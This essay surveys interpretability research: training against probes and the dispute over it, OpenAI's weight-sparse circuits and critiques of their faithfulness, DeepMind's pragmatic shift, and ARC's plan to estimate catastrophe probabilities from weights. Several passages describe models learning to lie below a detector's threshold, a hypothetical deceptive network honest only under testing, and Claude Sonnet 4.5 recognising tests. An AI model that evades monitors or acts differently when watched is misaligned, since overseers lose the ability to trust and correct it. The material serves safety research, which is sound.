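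Another limitation of AUROC is that it depends only on the order of the scores, so a monitor with a fixed threshold can fail even when the AUROC is perfect. *Drop the Act* (2026) used a probe in reinforcement learning to reduce "theatrical" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing out steps after it has settled on an answer. On programming tasks with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, theatrical reasoning fell while the frozen probe's AUROC stayed at 1.000. The labels came from forcing the model to answer, not from the probe, so this is good evidence that the probe could still rank the answers, but it doesn't show whether a fixed threshold would still have worked. One of Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models lied in 93% of its answers, and nearly all of these lies scored below the detector's threshold. Many still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but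 also raised more false alarms.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* offers weaker evidence on both kinds of training, from a single run with Gemma-3-1B. In one test, the model was trained to imitate toxic comments, with a frozen probe's toxicity score added to the loss as a penalty. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 35% with the probe and to 38% without it. With 100 test prompts, that 3-point difference could easily be chance. In another test, the probe only chose which of the original model's replies to prefer, and DPO trained the model on those preferences. Toxicity fell from 23% to 14%. An ordinary text classifier in the same role reduced it to 11%.

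### Shaping training without a score

Developers can also use a model's internals during training without rewarding or penalising any measurement of them. Goodfire gives the example of a model trained on mathematics written in the style of a pirate, which gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks each gradient update into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes activations as combinations of a few labelled features. It aims to keep the parts that concern mathematics and remove those that concern pirate speech.

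Deleting the pirate features from the gradient does not work for long, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model learns another way to produce it. Goodfire's principle is to avoid fighting gradient descent, and the company lists two published methods among its inspirations. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes chosen directions from the activations during training, so the model must learn the task without them. Preventative steering adds the direction for an unwanted trait during training and removes that direction afterwards. Adding the direction reduces the pressure on the weights to produce the trait themselves.

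In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, who worked on concept ablation, reports that it "seems to somewhat work". He thinks such methods are most promising for problems like emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways. A model can learn the narrow task without the broader misbehaviour, so gradient descent can find another solution. The important test is the model's behaviour on questions unlike its training data, since a low reading on the removed direction would prove little.

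These methods don't train the model against a tool's score, so training can't teach the model to fool one. But researchers still have to know which directions to remove or add. If their labels are wrong or incomplete, the unwanted trait can develop in a part of the activations they didn't change.

### The dispute over the "forbidden technique"

Zvi Mowshowitz argues for forbidding all such training. He warns developers who train on an interpretability technique, "You will rapidly lose your ability to know what is going on". *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the process to natural selection. Training for capabilities keeps producing new bad habits and the interpretability tool removes the ones it catches, so after many rounds the remaining habits are the ones it misses.

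The experiments support part of this. The frozen probes in Zurich and Tübingen stopped working as their loss fell, and models trained with GRPO learned to tell the lies that a weak detector missed. But even after training against a frozen probe had failed to change the behaviour, newly trained probes could still detect the property in question, so training had defeated a particular probe without removing the information from these models.

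Training only on outputs, which is Mowshowitz's alternative, may not protect interpretability tools either. In the toxicity experiment, fresh probes scored an AUROC of 0.77 after DPO with the text classifier, compared with 0.93 when one probe had chosen the replies and 0.99 when ten probes had. The result comes from one run on a small model and surprised the researchers, but it is a reason to measure how ordinary training affects interpretability tools rather than assume that it leaves them intact.

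All training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and Nanda also sees no fundamental reason to accept proxies based on behaviour but forbid those based on internals. A commenter on his post added that developers have long used something close to a probe, because a reward model is often a language model with a linear readout on its final layer, and that nothing very bad seems to have happened to interpretability as a result. But a reward model is usually a separate network that reads the trained model's text, so it resembles Goodfire's frozen copy more than a probe on the model being trained.

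So far the evidence goes against Nanda's worry about refitting a probe during training, since refitting made the training work and fresh linear probes still succeeded afterwards. But the experiments used short fine-tuning runs with a penalty for drift, and the researchers leave open whether the result would hold under stronger optimisation.

His main argument for the research is that some goals may be easier to specify through internals than through outputs. A developer might want to know whether a model did something for the right reasons or only because it detected that it was being watched. Mowshowitz cares about the same cases because developers most need a working tool there. None of these experiments tested such cases; they involved false claims, toxic replies, harmful instructions, and lies that contradict facts in the prompt. The experiments were possible because a judge can identify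 all of these from the text, without access to the activations.

Critics also want to keep interpretability out of training so that it can serve as a final test. Nanda replies that nobody has shown it to be useful for that yet, and that he does not know of a lie detector he trusts. This weakens the case for reserving today's probes for testing, but it gives little reason to train on them. A detector that misses too many cases to be a good final test will miss the same cases in training, where many rounds of updates can push the model toward them.

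Goodfire proposes to train with some tools and test with others. The training tools have to be fast because they run constantly, while the examination before release can be slower and more thorough. Goodfire would reserve its most expressive tools, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, for that examination. It concedes that its most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent information, so training that defeated one might weaken others. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* would instead require companies to run their evaluations on the version of the model from before it was trained with interpretability tools, and to keep that version as widely available as the new one. Outsiders would then have a baseline, but it would not show whether the new version had learned to hide something.

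The two sides disagree less than the slogan suggests. One critic wrote below Nanda's post that the objection was to Goodfire helping leading AI companies train on internals for money, not to research as such. Nanda answered that he was pretty sure this was not Goodfire's main plan, and he does not claim to know whether using these methods on the most advanced models would do more good than harm. The experiments are a good argument for more research on models nobody will deploy, but a poor one for training a leading company's next model this way, because the successes depended on a judge who could check the answers and on an accurate detector, an honest starting point or a probe that kept up with the model.

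### Why fuller explanations are a separate question

The frozen probes failed because they kept measuring the same place while the model's representations moved. Refitted probes did better because refitting updated them to match the new representations. A full account of the network might do better still, and it is the only exception to the ban that Byrnes allows for language models.

The probe experiments cannot settle whether he is right to make the exception, partly because fitting a probe requires labelled examples. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers fitted and refitted their harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. A developer who suspects that a network is B has no comparable set, because B behaves honestly on every input in training. A probe fitted to other kinds of lying might or might not detect B's dishonesty. A full account of the weights would not depend on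 such examples, so a probe's failure would not show that the account must fail.

The successes do not carry over easily to full explanations either. Refitting a small probe after every update takes little compute, but a full explanation would have to be revised to match changes throughout the network. Goodfire describes this as perhaps the hardest technical problem it faces, because the meaning of a model's components drifts during training. A longer explanation also contains more approximations, and gradient descent could exploit any that affect the score. Goodfire thinks the field is only beginning to understand circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular behaviours, so researchers do not yet have a complete explanation of a large language model to train against.

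## OpenAI's sparse models and the case for full understanding

Researchers usually try to explain language models that were trained for performance, but a team at OpenAI trained small ones to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the models' weights to be zero, then traced how the models carry out simple tasks. In a summary for a wider audience, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the team called this "a very ambitious bet" and said that fully understanding the most powerful models was still a long way off.

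Superposition is the obstacle the OpenAI team hoped to remove. A network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts and its activations don't correspond to any single one. One hypothesis is that an ordinary network approximates a much larger one with far fewer connections per neuron. The team tried to train something like that larger network directly.

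### Setting most weights to zero

The models are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and are trained to predict the next token in Python code. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which its layers read and add to in turn. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while MLP layers process each token separately. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every number in the list.

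After each gradient update in training, Gao and colleagues keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has six weights and the rule allows two to be nonzero. If an update produces 0.80, −0.03, 0.41, 0.02, −0.55 and 0.10, they keep only 0.80 and −0.55. Training still computes a gradient for every weight, so a weight at zero can return if a later update makes its absolute value larger than that of one of the weights that were kept.

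The models start dense, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The team also sets about three quarters of the activations to zero. One table stays dense, and it adjusts each prediction based only on the latest token. The table is easy to interpret, and without it the few remaining weights would have to store which tokens commonly follow which.

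Under this rule, spreading a concept over fifty neurons uses up connections the network could use for something else, so gradient descent favors keeping each concept in a few neurons.

### Finding a circuit by pruning

The team wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations of some code. In one task, the right continuation depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

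For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A circuit here is a set of nodes joined by edges, which are nonzero weights. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. These nodes are much smaller than those in many earlier circuits, which used whole attention heads containing dozens of channels each.

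The search gives each node i a mask mᵢ, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes. It replaces the node's activation xᵢ with

mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̄ᵢ

where x̄ᵢ is the node's average activation over the training data. The weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the masks, to minimise

L_task + c·Σmᵢ

where c is the price of keeping a node. (A mask that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the team substituted the slope of a smooth curve.) The circuit has to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

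Freezing a node at its average value is called mean ablation. It removes the node's information about the current text but keeps the average value, which later layers may rely on as a constant. If the model still does the task with every node outside the circuit frozen, the circuit is sufficient. The team also ablated the circuit and left the rest of the network intact. Performance collapsed, so the circuit was necessary too.

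### A circuit for closing quotation marks

Python accepts text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

First, two neurons in the earliest MLP layer process the opening quotation mark. The detector neuron is positive for either kind of mark, while the classifier neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

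Next, an attention head in a later layer copies the classifier's value to the end of the text. An attention head computes a query at the current token, and a key and a value at each token up to that point. It multiplies the query by each key, converts the products into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In this circuit, the detector supplies the key, the classifier supplies the value, and the query is roughly constant.

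In an invented example, the query is 1, and the key is 6 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The opening mark then gets a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95%. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other values are near zero, the head outputs about +0.95 or −0.95, and the sign determines the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues checked some of this account separately. Replacing the query with a constant across the whole training distribution raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for deleting the head's output. The query is therefore nearly, but not exactly, constant. Some of the nodes, but not all, had the same meaning across all the training data.

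The researchers chose three tasks that looked simple and interpreted the circuit for each by hand, spending about a day per circuit. The second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1. After ten tokens, a flat list with one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But after a hundred tokens, the nested list gives 0.02, which is below the threshold.

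The team therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with nothing pruned. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. Making the list longer also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. For alignment, a full account should provide predictions like this about inputs that nobody has tried, deduced from how the model works. But this failure is very simple, and anyone could have found it by testing long lists.

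### Smaller circuits and more expensive models

On average, pruning a sparse model gave circuits about one sixteenth the size of those from a dense model that predicted code equally well. The difference looks larger in comparison with the circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2022 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. This task involves completing sentences such as "When Mia and Leo went to the shop, Leo gave a book to" with "Mia". Their circuit contained over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in all, and they did not try to explain the MLP layers. Leo Gao, writing in a personal capacity in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, points out that the new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

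The new test is also somewhat stricter because it freezes the other nodes at their averages over all the training data. The 2022 work used averages over examples of the task, which can leave information about the task in place. But Wang and colleagues explained an existing model, while the OpenAI team explained models they had built for the purpose. Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder and guesses the techniques could extend to existing models.

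For a given size of model, setting more weights to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better, but Gao and colleagues have not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At that ratio, if a dense model cost $10 million to train, a sparse model of similar ability would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

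Part of this gap is permanent. AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros do not form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. The team concluded that weight-sparse models can never match dense ones in efficiency and are unlikely to reach the abilities of the leading models. A team member, commenting on *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, called the 100-to-1,000 figure quite pessimistic because the team had concentrated on getting the method to work at all. A tenfold improvement would still leave the figure between 10 and 100.

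The alternative is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. The team trained sparse models alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. In one test, the input was a double-quoted string, and the team set the sparse model's quote classifier to the value it takes for single quotes. Carrying that change across the bridge made the dense model much more likely to produce a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The team describes these results as preliminary.

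### Whether the circuits are faithful

A circuit can perform a task in a different way from the original model. In 2022, Chan and colleagues proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which Gao and colleagues reduce to two conditions. If an explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, swapping one for the other must not change performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing the node's activation with its value on any other text from the training data must not change performance either.

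In the quotation circuit, the first condition means researchers could take the classifier's value from one double-quoted string, insert it into another, and get the same answer. The second means they could fill every node outside the circuit with activations from unrelated code without changing the answer. Mean ablation is an easier test because it replaces those nodes with fixed averages, which removes variation that might disturb the circuit.

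The OpenAI circuits meet the first condition on only some tasks, and in early tests the second condition was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is still informative, even though it is a weaker test. Freezing nodes at their mean values puts the network in an unusual state, and they expect this to hurt performance far more often than it helps, so the test should rarely make a circuit look better than it is.

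That would be a good argument if the frozen nodes were chosen at random. But pruning searches a huge number of combinations for one that gives a low loss, so it can find the rare combinations that help. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found evidence of this problem in two-layer sparse models trained on simple stories. Drori largely reproduced the main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits also looked interpretable.

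Drori then tested pruning on a nonsense task that the model had never been trained to do, so no circuit for it should have existed. In the ordinary version of the task, the model reads "when leo ran to the beach," and continues with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the ordinary task had about 10 nodes.

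Another test checked whether pruning could produce circuits that follow the wrong rule. In prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right continuation is "him", matching the gender of the first name. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the wrong rule and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, while the full model got 81% of those cases right.

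Some nodes also changed meaning after pruning. One was positive for male names in the original model and negative for female names in the pruned one. In another circuit, the original attention head put most of its weight on the name, while the pruned head spread its weight evenly, which worked only because the other tokens contributed almost nothing. Someone who read the pruned circuits would therefore have misunderstood how the original model worked.

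Drori mostly set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages (mean ablation), but acknowledges that mean ablation might have been more faithful. Mean ablation would have required about 100 nodes for the task of matching a pronoun to a name. The results therefore reflect a fault in the pruning method and are little evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile. They do show that a small circuit with a low task loss can misrepresent the model, which is a serious problem if circuit size is the main measure of progress.

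A commenter who works on another method had seen the same thing and suggested a remedy. If a node really is irrelevant, it should not matter whether anyone ablates it. The commenter's group therefore lets an adversary choose which of the nodes outside the circuit to ablate. The circuit K has to keep the loss low in the worst case,

max L(S), over all sets S of nodes outside K

where L(S) is the loss with the nodes in S ablated. A circuit that works only because certain ablations cancel each other out will fail when the adversary restores some of them. The adversary has to make the same choice for a whole batch of examples, since otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in each one.

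### Gao's argument for continuing

Gao concedes that every existing interpretability technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can devise, so the field relies on weaker ones, such as mean ablation. Gao thinks researchers can still make progress by passing stricter and stricter tests, much as developers made AI more capable without agreeing on a definition of general intelligence. But Gao also thinks they have little incentive to do so, because a result on a stricter test looks no more impressive than an earlier result on a weaker one, and nobody wants to publish it.

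One reason to pursue full understanding is that it could make models easier to debug. A programmer can insert print statements and learn a little from each run, or use a debugger and see at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding could help in the same way when two hypotheses about a model predict the same behaviour, for example when one of them is that the model is scheming. Another reason is that future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and developers who know why an alignment method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

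Both points apply to networks A and B, but they only give reasons to want full understanding, not to expect it. Gao admits that full understanding might be impossible and defends pursuing it as a big bet with a big payoff. Gao's next milestone is an interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018, which might reveal recurring patterns that would make GPT-2 easier to explain.

### The objections

The commenter on Gao's post who doubted that a person could keep all the detail of an AI system in mind also objected to the label "ambitious". The commenter asked why the work should still be called ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settle for good approximate arguments that no hidden structure would overturn their answer. The commenter also disliked the habit of praising a goal that is probably impossible and then proposing to try for it, but supported most of the actual research, partly because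 it seemed likely to carry over to very different AI systems.

The commenter's practical objection is self-repair, in which other components compensate for the loss of an important one and can make it look unimportant. The sparse circuit results partly address this objection. When Gao and colleagues ablated a circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance collapsed even though the rest was free to compensate. But this result covers only simple tasks in small models, which may have few other components that could compensate.

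The most prominent change of direction came from Google DeepMind, where Neel Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to whatever work on model internals helps most with safety. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still leave errors that show no sign of going away, and today's important behaviours involve long chains of reasoning and tool use, which make the algorithm to be explained far more complicated. The team also saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough for leading companies to use. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision he once had for the field is probably dead.

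Their motivating example is directly relevant to network B. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that its rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They found this direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and it worked better than anything from sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on.

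This is a success for partial understanding, and the ambitious programme has achieved nothing comparable on a deployed model. But it also has the weakness that worries Gao. The DeepMind team describes the fix as partial, and without a fuller account of the model we can't tell how much test recognition remained or whether the true rate was above 8%. Developers who find a large problem after such a correction can still act on it, but those who find 0% have much less reason to be confident in the result.

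The DeepMind team regards ambitious work as one bet among several and wants people to judge it by whether it helps with concrete tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers hid in a model. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be used for, and that demanding a payoff within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The bracket circuit shows that the tests of understanding and practical usefulness can be combined, since predicting a new failure is a concrete task that requires understanding.

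Dan Hendrycks has criticised the field for longer. He and Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* in May 2025. In a comment on the DeepMind announcement, a writer who is evidently Hendrycks (he mentions leaving interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*) called the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed the approach's long dominance on a culture of "genius worship". Genius worship may explain why so many people joined the field, but it does not show that the goal is out of reach. Gao and colleagues raise the more important worry that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case better tools would produce accurate circuits that nobody could understand.

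### Other routes in 2026

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines how much of a sparse model people can explain beyond a few chosen circuits. It tests weights one at a time in one of OpenAI's sparse models and in a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, with another dense model as a control. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones. This is encouraging because Gao had written that randomly chosen neurons and connections were generally much less interpretable than those in the isolated circuits. However, explaining each weight separately doesn't explain what thousands of them do together.

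Parameter decomposition tries to get similar benefits from a dense model, without training a sparse one from scratch. It writes the model's weights as a sum of simpler components, aiming for only a few to matter on any given input. The commenter who proposed the adversarial test works on this method and said the group first trained its decompositions with randomly chosen ablations and later with adversarial ones, because simpler ablations gave misleading results about what causes what.

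Anthropic's circuit tracing scales furthest, with some loss of rigour, and researchers have used it on production models. It replaces the MLP layers with a more interpretable substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, and graphs how features in the substitute lead to a particular answer. But according to Gao and colleagues, it does not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and it gives clean circuits only for one prompt at a time.

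*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a further problem in a toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps, which matched the model's behaviour but hid how the model produced it. If a real model first detected that it was being tested and then used that to select its answer, a graph built from such a transcoder might show the two steps as unrelated influences on the answer.

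The substitute may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons describe a dense model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they built a method for tracing circuits through the neurons. This removes one source of error, because the neurons are part of the model. But a sparse circuit of neurons can still be hard to understand if each neuron has several meanings.

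### Sparse circuits as a training signal

None of these results involves training against a circuit. Gao and colleagues trained their models to be sparse, and sparsity is a count of nonzero weights, so a model cannot appear sparse without being sparse. But gradient descent can meet the sparsity limit and still spread a concept over several nodes that also do other work, and the team found some of this in the circuits for harder tasks. Training on more data generally made the circuits larger even as the models improved, so ordinary training worked somewhat against interpretability despite the limit.

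The circuits have passed a moderate test of faithfulness, the first requirement for a training signal, but failed the strict one. Drori's search changed only the masks, yet it still found a nonsense circuit that gave a false explanation with a low loss. Training against a circuit would also change the weights, which would give gradient descent many more ways to make a false explanation score well.

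Coverage is further off, because OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted, and the models are tiny. In a comment on leogao's (2025) forum post announcing the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it could scale to the circuitry for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves much more than two neurons and two attention channels.

Pruning, like fitting a probe, needs examples to start from, and a developer who suspects that a model is B has no examples of the dishonest behaviour. Sparse models may offer a way around this, because someone could start at a node and follow its edges without any examples. The four main components of the quotation circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, 9 of which the circuit uses, so the team is optimistic about tracing it this way. The bracket circuit only counts brackets, but its six channels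 have 283 edges, and parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. The team thinks it would be difficult to trace without task data.

Bridges do not solve this problem for dense models. Their training makes the sparse model match the dense one on the training data. If B's dishonest mechanism never affects anything on that data, the sparse model can match B perfectly without containing that mechanism. The team suggests training a bridged model on a narrow set of important situations, such as deception, but this would help only if those situations activated the mechanism.

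Keeping an explanation valid while the weights change would take a lot of compute and human work with current methods. For each combination of model and task, the team ran 256 pruning jobs to find good settings, or 5,120 per model across all 20 tasks. They then spent a day interpreting each of the three circuits they chose. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers redid their probes after every update, but nobody could repeat this pruning and interpretation that often.

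Sparse weights might have one advantage here, though neither Gao and colleagues nor Drori tested it. In a dense model, gradient descent can move a concept to a new direction through tiny changes in millions of weights. In a sparse model with a fixed number of connections, a new route needs new connections, each of which must replace an existing one. A developer could list the connections that appeared after the penalty was added and examine those first. Testing this on a small model would take little compute. Researchers could penalise the quote classifier, keep rewarding correct quotation marks, and see whether the old circuit disappears, moves or breaks into pieces too small to recognise.

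Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large, even on optimistic assumptions, and think researchers may need automated systems to make sense of them. If software has to interpret the circuits anyway, it is less clear why they should be readable by people.

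## ARC's plan to estimate catastrophes from the weights and train against the estimate

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) intends its explanations to be used by software. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows an explanation to be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to a person.

In June 2026 Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, set out how the organisation hopes to align a powerful AI in this way:

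1. Software watches the network train and detects structure as gradient descent adds it to the weights.
2. The software converts that structure into advice, which is ARC's current name for the formal explanation.
3. An estimator takes the weights and the advice and deduces how the network behaves, without generalising from sampled outputs.
4. Given a description of the inputs the network may meet, the estimator returns a number that matters for safety, such as the probability of a catastrophic failure.
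5. Gradient descent changes the network to lower that number.

ARC's plan would let a developer train against a catastrophe that has never appeared in testing, without a single example of an input that causes it, whereas probes and pruned circuits need examples. ARC cannot yet do this for a trained language model, and the plan depends on several unproved conjectures.

### Where the plan came from

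The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began in 2021 with the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it knows when the evidence its overseers see may be false. In ARC's stock example, a model guards a diamond in a vault and could fool the cameras. In 2022 ARC proposed heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent until someone points out a reason they are not. Later that year it suggested using them to spot outputs that look good for an unusual reason. ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* lists the work that followed, including a draft method for scoring explanations and a study of how to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models. In that study, a method inspired by heuristic arguments did better than plain sampling but worse than methods that search for inputs that trigger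 the rare output. Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, describes what the team did next in his talk *Low probability estimation*. It turned to simpler networks with random weights and adopted what it calls the matching sampling principle, which gave ARC its first benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough.

### The number in the loss

ARC's starting point is a catastrophe detector C, which labels an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. A developer might build one from several existing language models that investigate each output at length. If M is the model and D is a probability distribution over inputs x, the chance of catastrophe is

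p = E[C(M(x))], for x drawn from D

where E means the average. The developer would then run two optimisations at once, one changing D to raise p and the other changing M to lower it. The first looks for the situations in which the model is most dangerous, and the second makes the model safer in them.

This scheme has two main weaknesses. A model cleverer than the detector might fool it, which ARC hopes to prevent with anomaly detection. Calculating p also takes a lot of compute, because catastrophes may be so rare that random testing never finds one.

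Some dangerous inputs may also be impossible to produce. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has published. A model might misbehave only when shown those primes. A tester can describe this input but cannot supply it. ARC wants to be able to train such behaviour out of a model even if nobody can factor the number, so D has to include distributions that nobody can sample from.

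The structure of M, C and D could make it possible to estimate p with less computation. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions hold together, and each holds on one input in a million. If the structure implies that the conditions are independent, p is (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ draws to find a single catastrophe. Measuring each condition separately takes about a million draws, or 3 million for all three. At a thousand draws a second, the separate measurements would take 50 minutes instead of 32 million years.

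Nearly all of this gain comes from the claim that the conditions are independent, and the 3 million draws do little to support that claim. If the conditions occurred together on one input in a billion, the true probability would be a billion times the estimate, but the draws would almost certainly miss it. This could easily happen in a network like B, whose bad behaviours tend to occur together when it is not being tested. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from analysing the network.

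The detector also has to represent what people care about. Winer calls what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano suggests using the estimator to find the probability that something would look horribly wrong if he investigated an incident. He expects this probability to rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. The test would miss a model that could survive any investigation. To reduce that risk, he would estimate the probability for an investigation that began by shutting down all the AI at the most damning moment. He thinks reliable estimates of this kind would provide most of what ARC wants, though he doesn't consider them foolproof.

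### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. For example, the estimator may not assume that the average loss is low because the loss is low on 100 random inputs, or that two neurons are correlated elsewhere because they are correlated on 100 samples. Winer extends the rule even to complicated objects derived from the network, because any of them might behave differently on unchecked cases.

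The rule, taken literally, can give answers that look odd. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs, and its average output is estimated as 0 based on a simple argument. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹, because the runs cover only 100 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and the estimator should return 1 only when the advice includes it. This requirement is useful for a network like B, which is honest on every input that anyone tries.

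Winer illustrates the rule with the Liouville function λ(i), which is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeats. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) is −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds 520 values of +1 and 480 of −1. The values add up to 40, so the sampling estimate of the average is 0.04.

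A mechanistic estimate could start by presuming that λ is +1 half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated. The checked numbers still contribute 40 to the total, but each unchecked number contributes 0, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If λ behaves like a series of coin flips, the true average is likely to be around 0.00003 above or below 0, so this estimate is off by about that much. Sampling with 1,000 numbers is typically off by 0.03. The person may still pick the numbers to check at random, but may not treat them as typical of the rest.

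Mathematicians had already proved that λ is +1 half the time. Winer described the second presumption as unproved, but said it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which was open when he wrote. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on the sum of the values of λ, which up to N grows no faster than N^(1/2 + δ) for any δ above 0. The estimate needs only this limit, which does not make the values independent in every sense. The proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, whereas the heuristic argument takes two sentences. This difference in length helps explain why ARC does not require proofs about networks, which may be at least as complicated as the prime numbers.

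Winer also associates "mechanistic" with breaking a terrifying object into pieces that "can't conspire against you". Studying neurons one at a time would not be enough, because deceptive alignment would consist in how they interact. Each piece has to be simple, and the pieces have to look uncorrelated to a smart observer with limited computing power. The values of λ meet both requirements, but in a neural network, much of the work is finding pieces that do.

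### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges its estimators against random sampling. Averaging N random outputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of a single output divided by N, or ε² times the variance when N = 1/ε². The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, given suitable advice, a mechanistic estimator can be at least this accurate with the same amount of compute.

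In symbols, M is now an architecture, θ its weights and |θ| the number of weights. The input has two parts, a context c and a random part x, and M_θ(c, x) is the number that the network outputs. (To estimate catastrophes, ARC counts the detector as part of the network.) The principle is that every architecture M has an estimator G, and every θ has advice π no longer than order |θ|, such that for every tolerance ε above 0:

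- G(θ, π, c, ε) takes time of order 1/ε² forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the network on one input.
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]], where E_c and E_x are averages over random c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x.
- G is mechanistic.

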